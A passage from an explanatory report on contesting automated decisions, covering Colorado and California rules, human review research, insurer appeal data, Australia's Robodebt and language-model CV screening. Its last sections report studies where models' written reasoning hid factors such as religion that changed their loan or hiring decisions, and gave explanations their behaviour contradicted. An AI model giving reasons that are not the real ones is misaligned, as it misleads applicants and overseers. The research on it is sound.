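The law doesn't cover content moderation or technology used to prevent fraud, and it covers work only where an employment relationship exists or may exist. It therefore probably wouldn't cover Uber's deactivations, at least for drivers who count as independent contractors. Insurers and health-care organisations that already follow certain other laws are also largely exempt.

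### The argument over Colorado's rules

The law requires Colorado's attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first formal draft to 11 August 2026. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. The clearest disputes are over how to prove that software influenced a decision and how much a company must reveal.

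*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes a presumption in the October draft that an output materially influenced a decision. The presumption applies if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence, for example that an employee independently reviewed substantial information.

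Crenshaw objects that a reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons, so the law could apply to a company because its software is accurate. That is a fair objection to treating agreement as proof. But a presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and the company has the records of what its employee read. Without the presumption, a refused applicant would have to prove what happened inside the company.

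The Chamber also wants the rules to exempt tools that apply criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, because such tools exercise no discretion. A broad version of this exemption might cover the invented bank, whose employees chose the weights and the threshold in advance. The applicant would then have no rights under the Colorado law, even though the decision came entirely from the formula.

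The draft would require companies to name their data sources, including data brokers, courts, schools and employers. It would also treat a person's final score or ranking as personal data that the company must hand over on request. If someone else holds the relevant data, the company would have 15 days to list everyone who has it. Crenshaw argues that companies can't trace every source that quickly, and that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. The Chamber would prefer companies to disclose categories, such as "public records".

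Being told only the categories of information used in a decision would be of little use to someone looking for a mistake. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, who imagines an employer telling an applicant that it considered "employment information". If the employer instead said that the file showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the applicant could check the record or question how the employer applied the requirement. Thornhill therefore asks for reasons specific to each decision, and for records of what human reviewers actually considered.

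SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, also asked the state to let companies deny human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card refusals, when review would be commercially unreasonable. The companies would have to clearly disclose their criteria. Denying review would save money, but knowing the criteria isn't enough for a person to correct a decision that misapplied them. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), have pushed for stronger rules.

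Federal law also limits what Colorado can require. The Fair Credit Reporting Act overrides state rules on some subjects, including certain duties of companies that refuse people because of a credit report. To avoid a conflict, Colorado's law does not require any disclosure that federal law forbids, and a federal credit notice is enough if it also meets the state's requirements. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date.

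### California's opt-out

California's rules cover fewer companies and a narrower range of software. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or gets more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The software must also "substantially replace" human decision-making.

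A company can avoid the rules by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If an employer's recruiters meet these conditions for every application, its screening software isn't covered in California but could still be covered in Colorado.

Where the rules apply, a company has to announce its use of the software before or when it collects the data, and explain how it would make decisions about people who opt out. It must either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Opting out could suit an applicant who expects the software to misread an unusual career, while an appeal would be more useful to someone who discovers the problem only after being rejected.

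People can also find out how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the company used that output. But companies don't always have to offer an opt-out or appeal. One exception covers some systems used in hiring or admissions only to assess a person's ability to perform, if the systems work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant who believes such a system has misjudged them may therefore get information but no appeal.

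### How much protection the rights give

Companies can weaken these rights by putting a human into the process, claiming trade secrecy, or waiting. None of these lets a company avoid its obligations entirely, but each is easier under some laws than others.

Adding a nominal human reviewer is risky in Europe because courts can examine what the reviewer did. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that people were involved in its decisions about drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the judges found the reviews were only symbolic. The drivers still had to bring a case before anyone tested Uber's account. Laws that cover decisions influenced by software, as Colorado's does, reduce this problem but lead to disputes over how much influence is enough.

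The same Amsterdam court held that Uber couldn't use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling later gave people across the EU a procedure for such disputes. Colorado, by contrast, lets companies withhold a trade secret as long as they notify the person that they are doing so. The statute provides no way for that person to have the claim checked, so anyone who doubts it can only complain to the attorney general.

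Delay is harder to answer. The French drivers complained in 2020 about deactivations that had begun in 2018, and the fine was still under appeal in late 2026, too long for a driver who had lost their income to wait. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse large fines on technology companies after years of litigation.

Private cases can move faster and get money to the people affected. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay dismissed drivers 584,000 euros in penalties over its lack of transparency. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that two people were affected and that Uber owed a further 4,000 euros for each day it failed to comply. Daily penalties remove much of the benefit of stalling, but someone still has to find a lawyer and bring the case.

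Colorado's new law gives people no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, a company can usually avoid an enforcement action by fixing a violation within 60 days of a notice, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two fifths of one full-time employee. Unless the attorney general adds staff, most individual complaints are unlikely to lead to a case.

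Even when enforced, these laws are clearer about information than about results. Huang and Grote leave the law to set how much evidence should overturn a decision, but most of the laws here have no such standard. If the invented applicant proves that a missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, EU and American law require the false record to be corrected. Under the bank's own rule, a score of 40 would then lead to approval, but neither the GDPR nor American credit law expressly requires the bank to make the loan.

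## Human review and appeals in practice

How much a right to human review helps people depends on how often reviewers find mistakes and how many people request a review. Researchers have tested reviewers in experiments, and American health insurers publish figures on how many refusals they reverse on appeal.

### What makes a review meaningful

Suppose the applicant sends the bank a creditor's letter proving that one of the three missed payments belongs to someone with the same name. The reviewer needs four things to put this right:

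- **Authority.** The reviewer can approve the loan, and doing so won't harm their career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns about targets for the number of cases handled, which can make every disagreement with the software costly for the employee.
- **Information.** The reviewer sees the letter, the payment record and the reasons for the score. Someone who sees only a score of 37 and a threshold of 40 can do nothing but confirm the refusal.
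- **Time.** An employee who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read the letter and check whose account it was.
- **Independence.** The reviewer forms their own view of the evidence and doesn't answer to whoever made the first decision.

A review can fail if the reviewer lacks information, authority or time. Even a well-informed reviewer can't change a decision without the authority to do so, and a reviewer who has that authority but only two minutes for the case will probably miss a relevant letter.

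Companies also involve people in automated decisions for reasons other than catching mistakes. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of consumer lending, notes that the human may be there to correct the system's recommendation, help users deal with the system, or be accountable when something goes wrong. Someone hired to be accountable may never correct a refusal.

How often reviewers agree with a model can be a misleading measure of their performance. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people, 10 of them wrongly. One reviewer reverses exactly those 10 refusals, while another reverses 10 at random and most likely misses every mistake. Both agree with the model 99 percent of the time. But if 200 of the refusals were wrong, any reviewer with that agreement rate would have missed at least 190 of them. A reviewer who upholds nearly every refusal is therefore suspect only if there is separate evidence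 that the model makes more mistakes than the reviewer corrects.

A bank could get that evidence by slipping files with known mistakes into the reviewer's pile and counting how many the reviewer corrects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases in training, and the same cases could serve as a test. The test works best for errors of fact. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that reviewers in Europe also have to protect fundamental rights, and that people disagree about what a fair hiring decision would have been. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to prove that a reviewer deferred to the AI. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now, but few rejected applicants could afford it.

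### Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Older experiments found that people rely too much on software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one from 1999 in which people doing a flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less with the automation. In another, from 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. But the influence doesn't always last. Judges in Kentucky at first changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

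In 2023, a European Commission team ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to study whether reviewers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play job and loan applicants. Participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received a sum that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back, as a stand-in for borrowing. The researchers then trained two kinds of model on the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models used neither feature.

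Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Some had no AI, some had a fair model's grades and some had a generic model's grades, with a breakdown of how each characteristic counted. Those with the generic model knew that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

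The warning made no measurable difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But the advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The fair model did not remove the professionals' bias about nationality, and their own preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it.

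These reviewers had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. In the researchers' tests, the generic banking model was right 91.7 percent of the time and the fair one 84.5 percent, and most participants would have earned more by always following the model they were given. The experiment therefore shows that telling professionals about discrimination is not enough when their pay depends on something else, rather than that they fail to notice it. Interviews with 13 of the participants support this. They saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness.

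The task was also quite unlike an appeal. Nobody had complained, and the professionals had only six facts about each person and could not ask for more. In an appeal, a reviewer with a creditor's letter, for example, has something specific to check. Participants said it would have helped to have guidance on when to override the model and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

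Software can make reviewers better as well as worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites its sources, for people who review debt claims when the defendant has not responded. A court can rule against the defendant by default, so the reviewer may be the only one who checks the creditor's papers. With the assistant, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent over 25 percent less time on each requirement. They made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance owed and 48 percent fewer about the debtor's address.

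The figures are for reviewers and software working together, so they don't measure how often reviewers noticed the assistant's mistakes. They do suggest that pointing reviewers to the relevant document helps a lot when they are short of time. At the invented bank, a tool that put the creditor's letter next to the disputed payment might help more than one that displayed the score again.

### What the appeal records contain

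Some of the largest published appeal records come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which about 33 million Americans, most of them over 65, got their public health insurance in 2024. These plans often require prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 7.7 percent of requests that year, or 4.1 million, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals at least in part.

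That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. More than 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, published figures for 2025 in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). They cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the lower reversal rate for Medicare Advantage can't be read as a decline. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received. The table adds KFF's figures for other American programmes. Those from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* cover bills that insurers refused to pay, whatever the reason.

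| Programme | Year | Refusals appealed | Appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers | 2025 | not published | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, largest insurers | 2025 | not published | 43% |
| Marketplace plans, refused bills | 2024 | under 1% | 34% |
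| Traditional Medicare | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

Automatic outside review may explain part of the gap between programmes. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which is for people on low incomes, and the marketplace plans that people buy for themselves do not have this automatic step. The health department's inspector general has suggested, according to KFF, that insurers review their refusals more carefully when they know that an outsider will see the ones they uphold. Marketplace customers have to ask for an outside review, and in 2024 they did so for only about 4 percent of the appeals they lost.

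None of these records separates refusals that involved AI from those that didn't, so they show how appeals work in a heavily automated industry but not how often its AI makes mistakes. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* reports a survey of 93 insurers in which 84 percent used AI or machine learning, though for many tasks besides prior authorisation. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, described in Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 61 percent of doctors were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing refusals. That survey measured doctors' concerns rather than actual refusals, and the association campaigns against prior authorisation.

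### What an overturn rate can show

Neither the share of appealed refusals that insurers reverse nor the share of all refusals that they reverse is the error rate. A reader may take an 80 percent reversal rate on appeal to mean that 80 percent of refusals are wrong, while an insurer may reply that it reverses fewer than 10 percent of all its refusals.

Take an invented insurer that refuses 100,000 requests. Patients appeal 10,000 of the refusals and the insurer reverses 8,000. Assume that every appeal reaches the right answer. Then 8,000 of the refusals were wrong and 2,000 were right, but nobody has checked the other 90,000. If all of those were right, 8 percent of the refusals were wrong. If all of them were wrong, the share is 98 percent. In general,

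A × V ≤ share of refusals that were wrong ≤ A × V + (1 − A)

where A is the share of refusals that people appeal and V is the share of appeals they win. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the limits are about 9 and 98 percent.

A better estimate requires checking refusals that nobody appealed. The invented insurer could draw 1,000 of its 90,000 at random and review them properly. If 50 turned out to be wrong, the best estimate would be 4,500 wrong refusals among the 90,000 and 12,500 overall, or 12.5 percent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure would probably be between 11 and 14 percent, a range of about 3 percentage points instead of 90.

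The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US health department's programmes, had experts review a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Thirteen percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them.

Patients appealed 7.5 percent of refusals that year and won more than four fifths of those appeals, so successful appeals made up at least 6 percent of all refusals. If all of these were among the wrongful 13 percent, only 7 or 8 percent of the unappealed refusals were wrong. Patients seem to have appealed mostly when they had a good case. Even so, at a 7 percent error rate, the 3.6 million refusals that went unchallenged in 2024 would include about 250,000 mistakes.

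This calculation is rough because it combines a small sample from one week with figures for a whole year and applies a 2019 rate to 2024. It also counts every reversal as a corrected mistake. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the appeal supplied a document missing from the first request, in which case the refusal may have been reasonable at the time. Insurers gave the HHS Office of Inspector General the same explanation, but the office found that the patient's existing records had been enough for some requests. It also found that insurers had applied their own clinical criteria, which went beyond Medicare's rules.

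Overturn rates are even less reliable for comparing companies. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5 percent of appealed refusals and Kaiser reversed 51.0 percent. Centene may have made more mistakes or been more willing to admit them. An insurer could also lower its overturn rate by rejecting good appeals.

### Why so few people appeal

An appeal takes time and sometimes money, which the person must spend before knowing whether it will succeed. Someone who wins may still have gone weeks without treatment. If an appeal takes two unpaid days off work, it may not make sense to contest the refusal of something worth less than two days' wages, even if the refusal is plainly wrong.

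Data on who gives up is scarce, but *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) closely examines why people do. The researchers interviewed people applying for land deeds in villages near Chennai, India, and for affordable housing in the Boston area, along with their advisers and the officials who decide. Neither process involved algorithms, but the researchers chose them because cities and development agencies are building software for such decisions.

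In the Indian villages, applicants lost income whenever they travelled to a government office, and officials sometimes claimed never to have received their papers. People also feared retaliation. Residents of one village said a local leader had put them lower on the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election. Villagers were still willing to contest decisions, especially together. In Boston, applicants generally had 10 days to answer a letter from the housing authority, and some immigrants thought an appeal would look ungrateful.

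One Boston applicant from El Salvador appealed successfully after the authority denied her priority for housing. She told the researchers that she still didn't understand why it had refused her. Her case manager had understood the reason and guided her through the process. She said she wouldn't appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody.

Her case counts against the idea that a better explanation will lead people to contest wrong decisions. She won without understanding the explanation, and would probably have given up if she had received a perfect one but no help. Advisers also prevented refusals. One noticed that staff were asking a client for information that the state's rules didn't require, which could have led to a refusal for an undocumented immigrant. A housing official said that some appeals took place only so that staff could sit down with the applicant and explain what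 the application needed. Explaining this by phone before the decision would have taken less effort for everyone.

People who are better off also want help. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read a realistic mock letter in which their own city accused them of renting illegally. The letter mentioned an AI system and penalties of up to 21,750 euros, and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The system was based on one that Amsterdam had designed to help officials decide which reports to investigate, but had not put into use by January 2024.

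Participants wanted to talk to the officials and to outside advisers to make sense of the information. They also wanted support from the city and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible for the decision. They were responding to an imaginary accusation, and 13 of the 21 had a background in computer science, engineering or law. Even they did not want to contest a decision alone, so a form and a deadline are unlikely to be enough for someone facing eviction.

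Some researchers therefore design tools for the adviser. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors, who help people deal with welfare agencies, on an interface for understanding and challenging a model that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors cared most about how the procedure worked and about exploring the model's predictions themselves. They wanted short, plain explanations and worried about how the information would affect clients emotionally. They also found that explanations could reveal possible grounds for a challenge. Only a trial on real cases could show whether such a tool gets more wrong decisions reversed, and the tool would help only people who can find a counsellor.

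The rules can also make the decision-maker pay for an appeal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes someone's post or suspends their account must tell them whether it used automated means. It must handle complaints free of charge and can't use software alone to decide them. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent, certified out-of-court body for little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays the body's fees. However, the body can't impose a binding settlement.

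### How Robodebt survived the appeals against it

Even a binding victory may help only the person who wins it. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes how fraud detection algorithms in several countries have led governments to wrongly accuse thousands of people, some of whom lost their jobs or went bankrupt. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people began winning appeals within months, but the government continued the scheme for more than two years.

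The scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. Where the government had no more detailed records, the software spread the income evenly across the period. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives 1,000 dollars for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person truthfully reported earning nothing. The software would then calculate that they had been overpaid and owed the difference.

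Staff used to check such discrepancies before the government claimed any money. Robodebt left that work to the people accused, who had to disprove the debt with payslips that could be several years old. Many no longer had them. The government could take the money out of later benefits or tax refunds.

Anyone who received a debt notice could ask the benefits agency for an internal review and then go to an independent tribunal free of charge. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of that tribunal, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. Other rulings against the government followed. But decisions at this level applied only to the case in question and weren't published. The government could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were public, but it accepted each ruling and kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

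The tribunal had nearly everything a meaningful review needs. It was independent, had the evidence and could cancel the debt in front of it, but it had no power over the formula. Each appeal the government lost cancelled only one debt, and most people who received a notice never reached the tribunal, so an agency in that position can lose every appeal and still collect most of the money.

The issue eventually reached open court in 2019, when Victoria Legal Aid, which is publicly funded, took two cases to the Federal Court. In the first, the government dropped Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued, which left the court little to rule on. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that November that a debt based on averaging was not valid, days after announcing that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

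A class action followed. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, and had collected about 751 million. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

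In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a credible review needs published timelines and remedies that fix the rule as well as the individual outcome. For Robodebt, this could have meant publishing the tribunal's decisions and requiring the agency, whenever it lost, either to appeal or to recheck every debt it had calculated the same way. People who never appealed would then have benefited from the March 2017 ruling, instead of waiting until 2020 for the government to announce refunds.

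## Decisions made by language models and AI agents

Robodebt's mistake was in one line of arithmetic, so fixing that line would have corrected every debt it affected, but a language model's decision may have no such line to fix. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to read a document and answer almost any question about it. An employer can give it a job description and a CV and ask for a score from 0 to 100. An AI agent uses a language model to work through many steps on its own, such as searching for candidates, reading about them online and inviting some to an interview.

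Researchers designed most tools for explaining and contesting decisions to work on models like the invented bank's, which uses three features and gives the same applicant 37 points every time. A language model has no fixed list of features, since any word in a CV, or its layout, might affect the score. It can also score the same CV differently each time. The employer may buy the screening from a recruitment software company, which rents the model from its developer. The software company can reword the instructions, and the developer can update the model, without telling the employer or the applicant.

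### One CV, screened ten times

Suppose an employer interviews anyone who scores at least 72, and its model gives an applicant 71. The applicant asks the employer to score the same CV nine more times with the same model and instructions. The ten scores are 71, 68, 74, 70, 66, 73, 69, 75, 67 and 70, so three of the ten would have led to an interview.

The CV alone can't explain the rejection, because the same CV also leads to invitations. This resembles predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about one person, except that here a single model disagrees with itself. (Different language models disagree too. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three of them reached different final judgements on 39 percent of CVs.)

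But the ten runs don't prove the rejection wrong. Their average score is 70.3, so an employer that averaged them would still reject the applicant. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the average over many runs might still reach 72. Forty runs would cut the margin to about 1 point. Ten runs can also miss the problem. If a model would invite someone in one run out of 20, all ten runs have a 60 percent chance of ending in rejection. The two sides also need to agree on the number of runs in advance, or either could stop when the results suit them. Three invitations out of ten seem enough to justify a review by a person, but not an automatic interview.

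Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured this kind of variation by scoring 572 CVs seven times with each of four models. Two were recent OpenAI language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which choose between fixed answers without writing text.

| Model | Verdicts that differ from the CV's usual one | Top-five candidates missing from an average run's shortlist |
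|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol rarely changed its verdict on whether a candidate fitted the job, but in a typical run about one of the five places on the shortlist went to a different candidate. Small differences decide who makes a shortlist, and the language models' coarser scores also produced more ties at the cut-off. The problem is probably worst for applicants near the cut-off. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96 percent of pairs where one was clearly more qualified. But according to the paper, many real applicants are likely to be closely matched when a firm screens hundreds of thousands for one job.

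A model's overall accuracy can hide inconsistent decisions about individual cases. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 research records twice. The two runs were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 sorted 94 records differently the second time.

A model that always gives the same answer isn't necessarily better. Laya's answers never varied between identical runs, but when Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a line about the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin, between 12 and 24 percent of the top-five candidates lost their place. This happened whichever group the addition suggested. Repeating the same run ten times would not have revealed this effect.

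Human recruiters are inconsistent too, and somebody has to miss out when there are only five places. Drawing lots among nearly equal candidates may be reasonable, but an employer that does this should say so instead of telling rejected candidates that others were better qualified.

### Asking the model for a counterfactual

An employer can still find counterfactual explanations by editing the CV, rerunning the model and checking whether the decision changes. It needs several runs per edit to tell whether the edit made the difference, and there are far more ways to edit a CV than to change three numbers. Asking the model what would have changed its answer is much quicker.

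*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can correctly give counterfactuals, which are changes to a case that would change the model's answer. The researchers gave seven models simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could ask about every one and find exactly where a model's answer changed. They then asked each model for counterfactuals and tested them on the same model in a new session.

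When the models could change as much as they liked, the counterfactuals nearly always worked, but many were useless. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46 percent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent on average. No model found the smallest working change in more than 32 percent of cases on any task.

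Inconsistent answers don't explain most of these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91 percent of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. A person who followed such an explanation could reach the target and still be refused again.

Larger models are better at identifying edits to an input that would change their answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models of different sizes on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of suggested edits that changed the model's answer. When asked to name the key evidence first, models suggested smaller edits that matched human judgements better, but fewer of those edits changed the answer. An employer that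 chose the most sensible-looking explanations could therefore end up with less accurate ones.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so today's models may do better. A decision-maker can check each counterfactual by running it through the model before sending it to anyone. An agent could do this automatically, adjusting the proposed change until it found a small one that reliably changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed this search in 2017, but here a language model would suggest the changes to try.

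### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer could simply forward it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied how well models' explanations of their own answers match their behaviour. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. The researchers calculated

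share of gap closed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80 to 86 percent, it closes 30 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy. The models' own explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap. They were also slightly more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

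However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it should not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

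Another way to test a model's reasoning is to plant a hint in a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning acknowledges its influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights this way. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40 to 90 percent of such cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests had found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

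In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced language models' decisions about hiring, lending and university admissions but went unmentioned in the models' reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on a loan application when they added a sentence about religion, but its reasoning never gave religion as a factor. It justified rejecting one version by saying the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approving the other by saying good credit outweighed the same debts.

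A single pair like this could be chance, because the researchers ran each version only once. But across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and religion appeared in the reasoning in only 12 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Most of the effects they found in hiring were between 3 and 5 points. The gender effects all favoured women, and the race effects all favoured Black candidates.

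A borrower who is refused a loan and told that their debts are too high would naturally dispute the debts. They might win that argument without learning what caused the refusal. A language model's written reasons are still useful for finding possible errors, such as a wrong date or a misread qualification. But a decision-maker overstates what it knows if it presents those reasons as the cause of the decision.

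### Recourse, what-if access and human review

Free text complicates recourse because it is so easy to reword. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways. With the six small language models they tested, changing the presentation altered 28.5 to 45.6 percent of comparisons between two candidates. For one model, the most disruptive change was jumbling the text, as can happen when software extracts a CV from a file, and the second most disruptive was polishing the prose with AI.

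These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the rates may not apply to those. But where wording matters this much, the easiest recourse is to rewrite the CV, which doesn't make the applicant any better at the job. If the software had jumbled an applicant's file, though, a new layout would only make their qualifications readable.

Nobody can list every CV a person could come to have, so nobody can check them all to prove that the person can't reverse a rejection by changing their CV. The random test by Cheon, Stewart and colleagues still works if someone can generate realistic alternatives. If the model's answers vary between runs, however, one approval among 299 alternatives may be luck, so the tester has to compare how often the model approves the original CV with how often it approves the alternatives.

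Promises to honour advice also become harder to keep. The "recourse receipt" identifies a model by a code calculated from its weights, and an employer that rents the model doesn't have those weights. The employer could still promise an interview to anyone who follows the advice, or pay the developer to keep the old version available.

What-if access, which lets people test alternative facts on the model, suits language models because an applicant can submit a corrected CV. It can reveal large effects, such as that of a missing degree, but is poor at detecting small biases. Adding a name or demographic detail to CVs pushed between 24.5 and 50 percent of candidates out of GPT-6 Luna's top five, but rerunning the unchanged CVs pushed out about 30 percent. An applicant who changes the name on a CV and gets a different result therefore hasn't shown discrimination, because the result might have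 changed anyway. They would need about 2,400 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in selection rate from 40 to 44 percent.

Human review is the remedy least affected by the move to language models, because a reviewer with the authority, information, time and independence to decide doesn't need to understand the model. In hiring, the reviewer should read the applicant's CV rather than the model's summary of it, which may contain the mistake. Asking the model to justify its score again would only produce another explanation that may be inaccurate.

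### Decisions built from arguments

A decision-maker can build a language model's decision from parts that people can dispute, instead of explaining the decision afterwards. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what this would require. The system has to explain itself, the person needs grounds for objecting, the two must be able to exchange information, and the system must be able to change when an objection succeeds.

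In one example, a lender gives loans only to people in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. A refused applicant could contest the result with evidence that their employer had encouraged a break for training. They could also contest the reasoning if it counts parental leave against them. A regulator could contest the rule on behalf of all applicants. The last two objections are possible only if the explanation reveals the rule, and a list of the features that most influenced the decision might not.

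Leofante and colleagues propose computational argumentation, which represents a decision as a set of arguments that support or attack one another. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built such a system. A language model reads policy documents, writes arguments for and against each option, gives each argument a starting score between 0 and 1, and states when it applies. For a new case, the model only extracts the facts. Ordinary software then removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates the strength of each option:

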